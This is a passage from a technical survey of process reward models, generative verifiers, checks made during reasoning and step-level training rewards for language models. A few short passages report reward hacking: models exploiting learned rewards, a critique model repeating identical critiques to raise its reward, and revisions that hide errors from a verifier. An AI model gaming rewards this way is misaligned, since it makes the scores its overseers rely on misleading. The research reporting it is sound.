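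To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, and the PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They applied the same filter to a larger collection to train the PRMs they released. The 7B version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72B version scored 78.3. The judge scores 61.2, so requiring the two unreliable sources to agree seems to have removed many of the mistakes of each.

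Answer selection improved much less than error finding. When choosing among eight solutions, the 7B PRM averaged 67.6% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. A 72B ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench but chose right answers 68.9% of the time, close to the 72B PRM's 69.3%. Selection mostly requires recognizing a right answer. In four older PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

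### Cheaper ways to clean the labels

Zhang and colleagues' filter depends on a large judge. Ding and colleagues avoided using one by dividing a model's success rate after each step by its success rate on the whole problem. If a model solves the divisibility problem 60% of the time from scratch and 10% of the time after the 48 line, the line scores 0.17. The one-success rule with eight rollouts would pass the same line 57% of the time. They used these softer scores only for the last steps before the apparent error, where misplaced labels are most common. The method raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model generating the rollouts.

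*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects the labels when rollouts recover from a wrong step. A judge model reads each successful rollout and stops counting it as a success for the step under test if the rollout explicitly revises that step. A PRM then trains on the corrected labels, its own score replaces any label that differs sharply from it, and training repeats. Ordinary rollout labels matched human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and the judge raised this to between 67% and 71%. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the judge alone and to 57.4 with repeated training added. In choosing among eight solutions, however, the final PRM only equalled majority voting (75.9% against 75.8%).

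Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels or final answers. They placed a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measured the probability that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to those signs. They scored many solutions together, which made the judgments more consistent, and trained the PRM to prefer the most probable error positions. The PRM's average F1 was 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the Qwen model scored solutions one at a time. That baseline is weak, since the same Qwen model scored 52.2 in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where it wrote eight critiques of each solution and the most common verdict counted.

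### Steps that a trace later withdraws

In ProcessBench, a model has to find only the first error, because a valid step built on a wrong one is hard to label. Many process reward models (PRMs) treat every step after the first error as wrong.

That rule fails on long traces, where a model may correct the 48 step or may have written it only as a guess that the final answer does not rely on.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report a result that may show this failure. They trained a PRM on part of PRM800K, in which labelling stops at the first error, and used it to choose among 8 to 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems. For all five ordinary Llama and Qwen3 generators, the PRM's choices were right more often than a single random solution. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they were right only 46.0% of the time, compared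 with 51.6% for a random choice and 62.4% for a verifier trained on final answers. But a much smaller Qwen3 model scored higher than 51.6%, so many of the distilled model's traces may have reached the length limit, and the PRM may have been choosing unfinished ones.

Their own PRM allows for recovery. For each step it predicts a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that the step removes an existing error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

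pₜ = (1 − αₜ)pₜ₋₁ + βₜ(1 − pₜ₋₁)

This is the two-state model of errors and recovery, with rates predicted separately for each step. If the 48 line has a break probability of 0.8, p falls from 1 to 0.2. If the next step replaces 48 with 24 and has a break probability α of 0.02 and a recovery probability β of 0.9, p rises to 0.92. A product or minimum of step scores would stay at 0.2 or below. The calculation also makes it possible to train the verifier on final answers, since the last p should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

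Gan and colleagues' PRM used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions labelled only by outcome. It averaged 74.4% in selection, about the same as Qwen's 7B PRM (74.1%). On ProcessBench it scored 65.8, well below Qwen's 73.5. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered its scores to 73.6% in selection and 64.5 on ProcessBench. The loss is small, but ProcessBench gives no credit for recognizing a repair, and its solutions average only five to nine steps.

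Yang and colleagues used labels that give credit for repairs, which requires someone to label the text after the first error. Gan and colleagues avoid the expense of this labeling, but their PRM has to learn what a repair looks like mostly from final answers.

### Verifiers that write a critique

Unlike an ordinary PRM, which returns only numbers, a generative verifier, or critic, writes an analysis before giving its verdict, so it can test a step with an example. In one ProcessBench solution, a model looking for an angle with the same cosine as 568° claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, acting as critic, tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step as wrong.

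Critics cost more to run because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allowed the critics it tested up to 32,000 output tokens per solution, which can be more than the solver used.

Zheng and colleagues' main finding was that prompted critics beat trained PRMs. The best published PRM they tested scored 42.1, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini. But the PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters. Prompted critics of that size did worse, scoring at most 32.6, and a 7B PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, more than a general-purpose Qwen critic with 32 billion parameters. The open critics also voted over eight critiques per solution. The comparison therefore shows that large critics beat small PRMs, but it doesn't show that writing a critique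 works better for the same compute. Qwen's 72B PRM later outscored all the open critics in the test but not o1-mini.

### Harder tests with open-ended proofs

The o1-mini result from 2024 already left little room for improvement, and it came from solutions by much weaker models, mostly to problems with a short final answer. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading their 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

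The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error. Llama and Qwen2.5-72B score lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench partly because their ProcessBench scores come from votes over eight critiques, while their Hard2Verify scores come from single critiques.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, critic | not reported | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, critic | not reported | 60.6 |
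| Qwen PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, critic | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, critic | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting almost every step, including claims proved for only one case. ReasonFlux-PRM, a 7B verifier designed for long traces, scored 28.7. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as worse than random guessing because they score below 50. A baseline of 50 suits a yes-or-no question, but a random guess at which of about nine steps is wrong would be right far less than half the time.

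Strong critics did better when they had to judge every step instead of naming the first error directly. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because each model's verdicts on its own steps were right more often than the steps themselves. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that accepted every step would agree with the graders on every correct step and no others, so its verdicts would be right exactly as often as the steps. Any useful ability to spot errors would make them right more often.

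Newer models find most of the errors in these proofs if users tolerate false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini check each Hard2Verify solution eight times and counted a step as wrong if any check flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. They also tested a method in which the model rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises and conclusion, and then checks each block alone. This method caught about as many errors and flagged 28% fewer correct steps. In one solution, an earlier block had shown only that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but a later block assumed that all the set's nonzero elements have the same sign. The model found this error by checking the later block against the exact statement of the earlier one.

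Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight checks. On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, a single check by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors that expert referees had identified, and the block method found 66%. The referees had identified only 24 errors, so the 12-point gap amounts to about three errors. About three-quarters of the errors reported by each method were real.

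### Do solver and verifier make the same mistakes?

A verifier that shares the misconception behind the solver's 48 step will approve the step, which limits how much checking can help. Suppose a solver misses 20% of its own errors when it checks its work. Adding a second verifier that independently misses 20% would leave 4% uncaught, while adding one that misses the same errors would still leave 20%.

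Repeated checks by one model seem to miss the same errors. When Barkallah and colleagues ran more whole-proof checks with GPT-5.5, the share of errors found hardly rose above 54%. Pandit and colleagues found that majority votes over up to 16 quick judgments by GPT-OSS-20B were no better than a single judgment, although voting should have helped if the judgments had failed independently. Letting the model reason longer did help, raising its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Tsui's experiment suggests that solvers have a similar problem, since models recognized few of their own uncorrected errors even when a user presented them.

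It is less clear whether a verifier is especially likely to miss mistakes by its own kind of model. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's trouble with its own errors may simply mean that those errors were subtler. Familiarity had a clearer effect on correct steps, with Gemini accepting 92.9% of those in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

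A verifier from the solver's own model family can still help if its training adds information. Zhang and colleagues built their 7B PRM from the same model that wrote the solutions it chose among, and it beat majority voting by 1.4 points. Its training labels came from known answers and a larger judge model, neither of which the solver had. Gadetsky and colleagues used neither source. They trained a PRM on a Qwen model's own judgments, and it chose among eight solutions from another Qwen model with 60.1% accuracy. An otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels reached 60.0%. Either the shared family did little harm, or choosing among solutions depends so little on finding errors that the harm did not show in the accuracy.

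None of these experiments tests equally capable verifiers from different families on the same errors, which would separate shared blind spots from errors that are hard to detect. Until someone does that, human labels remain the safer test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular if the same family of judge models supplies the training rewards and grades the result, because the grader will overlook the same mistakes that the rewards allowed.

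## Checking steps while the model is still reasoning

If a verifier finds an error in a finished solution, a program can only choose another solution or ask for a new one. If it finds the error while the model is still writing, the program can intervene before the model builds on it. Systems that do this repeat a loop of three operations:

1. Extract something checkable from the unfinished trace, such as an equation or a move in a maze.
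2. Verify it with a program, a logic solver or another model.
3. Respond by letting the model continue, rolling the text back, or stopping without an answer.

In the divisibility example, a program could extract the false claim about multiples of 48, test it on the numbers up to 100 and correct the model before it reached 26.

### How interwhen works

Extraction is difficult because reasoning models write loosely. A model may propose a move in a maze, reject it and return to it later, so a program that searches the text for moves can't easily tell which ones the model currently accepts. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, a project led by Microsoft Research India, get around this by asking a copy of the model:

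1. After a set number of line breaks, a program copies the question and everything the model has written so far.
2. The program ends the reasoning in the copy and adds the opening words of a short report, such as "The expression that I found till now is". The copy completes the report, which takes about 20 tokens for an arithmetic puzzle and up to about 800 for other tasks.
3. A checker tests the report while the original model keeps writing, so a check that passes causes no delay.
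4. If the checker finds an error, the program deletes whatever the original model has written since the copy, inserts a description of the error, and lets the model continue from there.
5. The program allows five corrections. If the checker then finds another error, the output is "No solution".

If the checker can confirm a complete answer, the program also ends the reasoning early.

The rollback removes only the text written after the copy. The mistake usually comes before that point, so it stays in the prefix, followed by a correction. The model no longer has to find the error, but it still has to act on the correction.

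### Results on five datasets

Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on five datasets. Python programs checked Maze, which has questions about the route through a grid, and the arithmetic in Game of 24, where the model must write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. The logic solver Z3 checked SpatialMap, which has questions about the positions of objects on a map, and ZebraLogic, which has puzzles about who lives in which house. The Lean compiler checked VERINA, where the model must write code or specifications in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check proofs.

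The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-30B and interwhen's token use as a percentage of the tokens used in ordinary reasoning. In Tree of Thoughts, a form of tree search, a model proposes several next steps and judges which to keep.

| Task | Ordinary reasoning (%) | interwhen (%) | interwhen's tokens (%) | Any of four attempts right (%) | Tree of Thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5 | 98.6 | 133 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
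| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 87.5 | 153 | 81.6 | 75.6 |
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 62 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| ZebraLogic, all puzzles | 95.5 | 97.9 | 106 | 99.5 | 17.2 |
| ZebraLogic, hardest puzzles | 79.2 | 89.6 | 103 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| VERINA, code | 56.1 | 71.6 | 134 | 74.6 | 51.9 |
| VERINA, specifications | 25.4 | 37.0 | 127 | 41.8 | 29.6 |

In their summary, Bhat and colleagues report gains of up to 15 percentage points using no more than 1.5 times the tokens of ordinary reasoning. The largest gain was actually 19.6 points, for QwQ-32B on VERINA code, but 3 of the 14 combinations of model and task exceeded 1.5 times the tokens, reaching as much as 1.87 times. Tree of Thoughts used about 6 to 18 times the tokens of ordinary reasoning and often did worse.

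The column for four attempts shows best-of-4 with a perfect verifier, using about four times as many tokens. When Qwen3-30B judged its own four attempts instead, best-of-4 did little better than ordinary reasoning on most tasks, and it fell to 70.3% on the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles.

For Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, however, a perfect verifier exists, because the checkers that interwhen uses can also test a finished answer. A program could therefore make a second attempt only when the first one fails. On the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles, at least one of two attempts was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for interwhen. The second attempt would be needed on 20.8% of the puzzles, so this method would use roughly 121% of the tokens of ordinary reasoning, or somewhat more if the failed puzzles have longer traces. Checking only finished answers would probably be more accurate here, with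 a modest increase in tokens.

### When intermediate checks add information

Intermediate checks are more useful when they test something the final answer doesn't show. For example, the answer to a maze question may be "three right turns", which looks equally plausible whether or not the route passes through a wall. A checker that tests each move can detect a move through a wall and give the model the location of the error.

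With Qwen3-30B, interwhen did better on Maze and SpatialMap than four attempts with a perfect verifier, so it must have solved some questions that the model got wrong in all four attempts. With QwQ-32B, interwhen also did better on SpatialMap (85.0% against 81.4%) but did worse on Maze (87.8% against 94.7%).

The checks account for only part of these gains. A prompt that told Qwen3-30B to write its intermediate results in a fixed format, with no checker, raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.5% on Maze and from 74.7% to 83.3% on SpatialMap. Adding interwhen raised these to 98.7% and 86.1%. Since interwhen asks for a similar format when the model finishes reasoning, the format may explain much of its advantage. On these two tasks, the checkers also reject some wrong final answers, such as a wrong count of objects, and let the model choose again. A second choice on a multiple-choice question raises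 accuracy even without a check of the reasoning.

Exact checkers also matter a great deal. Bhat and colleagues tried having the model criticize and revise its own complete solutions, which lowered accuracy in 8 of the 14 combinations. QwQ-32B fell from 74.9% to 63.2% on SpatialMap. This feedback differed from interwhen's in both timing and reliability, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Still, most of interwhen's success is evidence for checking steps in tasks where someone can write an exact checker, rather than for checking steps in general.

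### Search guided by a PRM

When no exact checker exists, a PRM can score unfinished solutions. In beam search, for example, a program might keep four unfinished solutions and have the model write six possible next steps for each. The PRM scores the 24 results, and the program keeps the best four and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. Monte Carlo tree search extends promising branches to a final answer and uses the scores of the finished solutions to decide which branches to explore next.

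*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these methods on 23 mathematics datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues built for it. The table gives average accuracy and the number of tokens the model generated, relative to eight complete solutions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Relative tokens |
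|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 1.0 |
| Best of 8, by the PRM's final step score | 72.7 | 1.0 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 10.9 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search used far more tokens than best-of-8 without improving accuracy. Monte Carlo tree search scored only 31.7% on one dataset, which lowered its average considerably. Without that dataset, it would average 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8, which is still a small gain for eleven times the tokens.

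The PRM's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this drop is unavoidable, but a search must use these weaker scores to decide which prefixes to keep. The model in this experiment was not a reasoning model, and its solutions averaged about ten steps, so the results may not carry over to long traces.

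*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compared methods at equal compute on school word problems, using a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. With a budget of four solutions, majority voting scored 53.0%, PRM guidance 59.2%, and an ORM that chose among complete solutions 66.8%. With a budget of 32, the ORM scored 82.7%, and its lead over PRM guidance grew from 7.6 points to 12.7.

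Some favorable results measure something other than correctness. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that guided search beat best-of-N on AIME 2024 by 120.2 to 92.9 with a 1-billion-parameter model. These figures can't be percentages of correct answers and appear to be reward model scores. A search for high scores will tend to find them, including scores that are high by mistake.

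A PRM can also guide the revision of complete solutions. A program scores a group of solutions, makes extra copies of the best ones, has the model revise each copy, and usually keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the original. This gives the model several chances to repair an error, but it also favors revisions that only make the error harder for the PRM to detect.

The scores may be more useful when combined with a vote. In *KARL* (2026), a model searched documents for short factual answers, and a vote weighted by predicted value beat both an unweighted vote and the single highest-scoring answer. But the gain can be small for reasoning models. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) used Qwen's 7B PRM to weight votes over the same 64 traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on AIME 2025, from 65.0% to 67.5% on another mathematics contest and from 68.1%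 to 68.7% on GPQA. The PRM also had to process every trace, so the gain at equal compute would be smaller.

Gambit replaces weak traces with new continuations of strong ones. It is still the best evidence for guided search with a reasoning model, but it is weak evidence about catching errors near the start.

### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can check whether a step follows from earlier ones if all of them are written in a formal language. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each step of a finished chain of reasoning into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" or "some" objects. The solver Z3 then checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones, contradicts them, or does neither. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common knowledge, and Z3 checks the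 step again.

For example, a text says that Charlie was born in 2005, and a step says that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't connect the two until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the step said "at most 15" instead, the solver would find it unsupported, because the premise only sets an upper limit of 18 and Charlie could still be 15 or younger. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would report a contradiction, but the translation left out the fact needed for that, which is that someone born in 2005 can't be much younger than 18 in 2023.

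They tested the method on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the accuracy of all answers after the model revised the reasoning that failed the check.

| Test | Accuracy of all answers (%) | Answers that pass the check (%) | Accuracy of those that pass (%) | Accuracy after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 74.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 82.0 |
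| SARA (tax law) | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 81.4 |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is good evidence that an answer is right, but on BioASQ an answer that passes is only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Between 44% and 84% of right answers failed the check, depending on the test. Some of these failures were justified, since a right answer can have unsupported reasoning. Revision raised the share of answers that passed by 8 to 15 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. The feedback had mostly made the model's reasoning easier to verify.

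*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) divides a finished trace into calculations, assumptions, deductions and a conclusion. A program reruns the calculations and checks that no step depends on a later one. A language model judges the deductions that the program can't test. If a step fails, the original model gets a description of the error and up to five chances to repair the trace.

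A translator that sees the trace might leave out a condition of the problem that the trace violates. One model therefore lists the facts and conditions from the problem alone before another translates the trace. With Qwen3-80B-Thinking, this scored 90.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 86.7% for translation in one stage, a difference of one problem. On 150 robot planning tasks, it scored 94.7%, compared with 88.4%. The protection is incomplete because the translator is instructed to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace, so the rule about multiples of 48 could still enter the list.

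VeryTrace raised the same model's accuracy from 83.3% to 90.0% on AIME 2025 and from 60.3% to 89.3% on the full set of planning tasks. Zhong and colleagues did not compare it with majority voting, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The program could check 81% of the calculation steps on AIME but only 3% on a test about family relationships. On that test, VeryTrace scored 70.0%, no better than the 70.3% for a method that has the model write and answer its own verification questions.

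Formal checks guarantee that a conclusion follows from the translated premises, but not that the translation is faithful or the premises are true. Suppose a translator translates "divisible by 6 or 8" as "divisible by 6 or 8 but not both". Then 12 multiples of 6 and 8 multiples of 8 meet the condition, so every step toward an answer of 20 could pass, although the right answer is 24.

Lean has the same limitation. Its compiler can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement matches the original question. In the VERINA experiments, the compiler gave feedback during reasoning, but interwhen required only that the code compile, and code that compiles can still compute the wrong thing. Many of the errors were in Lean's syntax, and the feedback included advice on syntax, so the large gains are weak evidence that Lean catches faulty reasoning.

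### False alarms

Checking more steps creates more chances to reject a correct one. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a faultless 60-step trace at least once is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

To keep this chance at 5%, the checker can wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of steps, or one in 1,170. If false alarms cluster in certain traces, the same rate affects fewer traces.

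A false alarm rate of 2% per step is realistic. VeryTrace's verifier rejected 11.4% of the correct solutions to ProcessBench's school problems and accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones. If the correct solutions averaged five steps, the false alarm rate was about 2.4% per step. Learned verifiers also reject many correct solutions, especially on hard problems.

The damage from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces of 60 steps each. 600 have no errors, and 400 contain an error that leads to a wrong answer. The checker finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. If the model gets feedback, it repairs half of the errors found, which adds 160 correct answers. The table varies how often a false alarm makes the model abandon a correct step and fail. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out false alarms in the repaired traces.

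| Response to a flag | False alarms that cost a right answer (%) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 600 |
| Discard the trace | 100 | 179 |
| Feedback that the model often accepts when it is wrong | 20 | 632 |
| Feedback that the model seldom accepts when it is wrong | 1 | 753 |

The same checker can reduce the number of right answers by 70% or raise it by 26%. Feedback stops being worthwhile if more than about 26% of false alarms turn a right answer into a wrong one.

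Requiring a second check to confirm an error before acting on it would reduce false alarms if the two checks made independent mistakes. The chance of a false alarm in a 60-step trace would fall from 70% to about 2%, although the share of errors found would also fall from 80% to 64%. Running the same deterministic program twice would not help, because it would repeat its mistake. If one of interwhen's checkers wrongly rejects a correct result, it will do so every time the model returns to that result, and the run may end with "No solution".

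The experiments also show that accuracy depends on how a suspected error is handled. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they restarted traces at every suspected trap and rose when they restarted only the traces that were unlikely to recover. The wording and position of feedback can matter too. Bhat and colleagues found that models followed corrections on VERINA better when the corrections appeared in a user message than in the model's own reasoning.

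Withholding an answer is sensible when a wrong one would be harmful, but it can also exclude a large share of the correct answers. Using the VeriCoT check as a filter on BioASQ would raise accuracy from 81.4% to 84.3% but leave three-quarters of the questions unanswered.

Rolling back the text also can't undo an action outside the trace, such as sending an email. *Introducing Interwhen*, a Microsoft talk by Lara and Sharma, describes checkers that a model generates from written policies, such as a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method. The system runs these checks in parallel for reversible actions. A check can prevent harm from an irreversible action only if the agent waits for the result.

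## Training models with rewards for each step

Checking a model's steps while it reasons doesn't change the model, so it can make the same mistake on the next problem. Training can instead use the results of these checks as rewards, so that the model learns to avoid the mistake.

Step rewards address credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps caused a trace to succeed or fail. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method behind R1, every token in a trace gets the same score. Suppose a trace treats 48 as the least common multiple of 6 and 8, counts the multiples of each correctly, and answers 26. The update makes the correct counting less likely along with the false step, whereas a step reward could penalize only the false step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the GRPO formula, which also divides each trace's total by its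 length. A token in a failed trace of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of one in a failed trace of 1,000, so a long elaboration of an early error weakens the penalty on the error itself.

### What a final answer reveals about an early step

Final-answer rewards can still work, because training averages over many traces. If traces that use 48 fail more often than traces that use 24, the updates will favor 24 on average. The number of traces this takes depends on the difference in success rates, and the two-state model of errors and recovery gives that difference exactly. With error rate e and recovery rate r, after k more steps a trace that was on track is ahead of one that was off track by

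(1 − e − r)ᵏ

With e = 0.02 and no recovery, the difference after 50 steps is 36 percentage points, and fewer than ten traces of each kind are usually enough to detect it. With r = 0.1, the difference is only 0.17 points, and detecting it takes about 400,000 traces of each kind. Final-answer rewards therefore work best for detecting early errors that persist. Errors that the model usually recovers from are harder to detect from the final answer, but they also reduce accuracy only slightly.

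Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a more general version of this decay. Each step blurs the distinction between good and bad earlier steps by a factor η, which is below 1, so the signal from a step shrinks as ηᵏ. With n traces and an initial signal of strength Δ², outcome data can evaluate only steps within about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

of the end. In Emadi's factory example, η is 0.85, Δ² is 0.2 and there are 10,000 test items, which gives a horizon of 47 stages. Ten times as many items would add only 14 stages. Extra traces for the same problem help even less if their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent traces.

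A label on an intermediate step restarts the decay, so Emadi recommends spacing checks evenly when all steps blur the signal equally. How much this matters for reasoning models depends on η in traces of thousands of tokens. Emadi's experiments used artificial chains and grade-school word problems, which are much shorter than such traces.

### When outcome data are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion about final-answer rewards in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They assume that every step has a hidden reward and that the data include only the total for each trace. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the totals. A shopper could work out individual prices the same way from enough different receipts that list the items but give only the total.

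Their main theorem is about how well the fitted rewards predict the total reward of a new model. The error is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C ln(M/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of traces, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain that step in that situation. For a fixed error and a fixed C, the data requirement grows as H³, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. This is a polynomial increase, whereas under Emadi's assumptions the requirement grows exponentially.

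The main disagreement is about coverage. C can stay small if many traces pass through the same situations, as routes through a maze do, because each trace helps to evaluate the others. But a language model's situation is its whole prefix, and two traces that differ in one early word never share a prefix again. C then depends on how much more likely the new model is than the old one to write a whole trace. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely to write each of 100 steps, it is about 14,000 times as likely to write the whole trace. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for methods that treat each token as a step. Their result can apply to long traces only if differently worded prefixes that contain the same partial solution count as the same situation. Emadi argues that even then, coverage can get exponentially worse with length.

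These results also assume a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It constructs a problem that is easy with a reward for each step but hard with a reward only at the end.

Jia and colleagues' theorem is about earning a high total reward, not reasoning validly. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that reaches the correct answer through a false step earns the full reward, and more outcome data will not change that. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it, since guessing and checking always earns at least as much as giving up.

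### A gap of n/ln n

*The Deterministic Horizon* compares the two kinds of data for a different task, training a verifier to judge whether an n-step chain reaches the right answer. According to its theorem, training with final-answer labels requires about n/ln n times as many examples as training with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The theorem assumes that two models can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. The gap would disappear if the intermediate steps added no information.

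This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. They study how to train the model that writes the reasoning, not a verifier, and their claim of equivalence ignores polynomial factors. Since n/ln n is smaller than n, their result allows a gap of this size. A factor of 20 can still decide whether a project is affordable, even if the two methods count as equivalent in theory.

However, the theorem's bounds don't support the gap. With T examples, the error is at most dn ln(T/n)/T for step labels and at least dn ln(T)/T for final-answer labels, where d measures the complexity of the models. For 20-step chains and 100,000 examples with step labels, setting these bounds equal gives about 1.4 times as many examples with final-answer labels, not 6.7 times. The thesis also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH problems, where its formula predicts 5.4. This is some evidence that step labels make verifier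 training more efficient, but many other formulas would also fit the measurement.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove that a learner given complete chains of reasoning needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on the chains' length, while a learner given only the final outputs may need a number that grows in proportion to length. But every chain in their setting comes from the process that the learner has to copy, so none contains an error. Their result therefore supports training on worked solutions more than it supports rewarding a model's own steps. Training on worked solutions probably explains most of the improvement in Uesato and colleagues' experiment.

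### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for leaving PRMs out of large-scale reinforcement learning:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned reward, and retraining the PRM to prevent this uses more computation and complicates the process.

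DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help rank finished answers and guide a search, but concluded that their benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computation. Its published example of reward hacking involves a reward model for helpfulness, not a PRM. Training against that model worsened performance on complex reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to judge responses and rewarded when its written critiques matched people's critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points appeared, the model wrote too many critiques, so the developers switched to a measure that also penalized points people hadn't made. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its judgments of the outcome got worse. After noticing this, the developers added an instruction to check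 for repetition first, which closes only that loophole.

Several later methods try to avoid these problems by changing what the step reward measures or how training uses it.

### Rewarding progress

A reward for correct steps can be easy to exploit because true statements are easy to produce. Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding progress instead, meaning the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. In the notation for prefix value, step t earns

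V(x, s₁ … sₜ) − V(x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

The table applies both rewards to a trace that makes the 48 mistake and corrects it. The values are invented.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward for correctness | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| "The common multiples are the multiples of 48." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Counts 16 multiples of 6 and 12 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
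| Notices that 24 is a common multiple and replaces 48 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.8 |
| "16 + 12 − 4 = 24." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | +0.1 |

The progress rewards add up to 0.4, which is the final value of 1 minus the starting value of 0.6. The intermediate values cancel, so a model earns no extra reward by making a mistake and then correcting it. Ten more restatements of the question would add 10 to the correctness reward and nothing to the progress reward.

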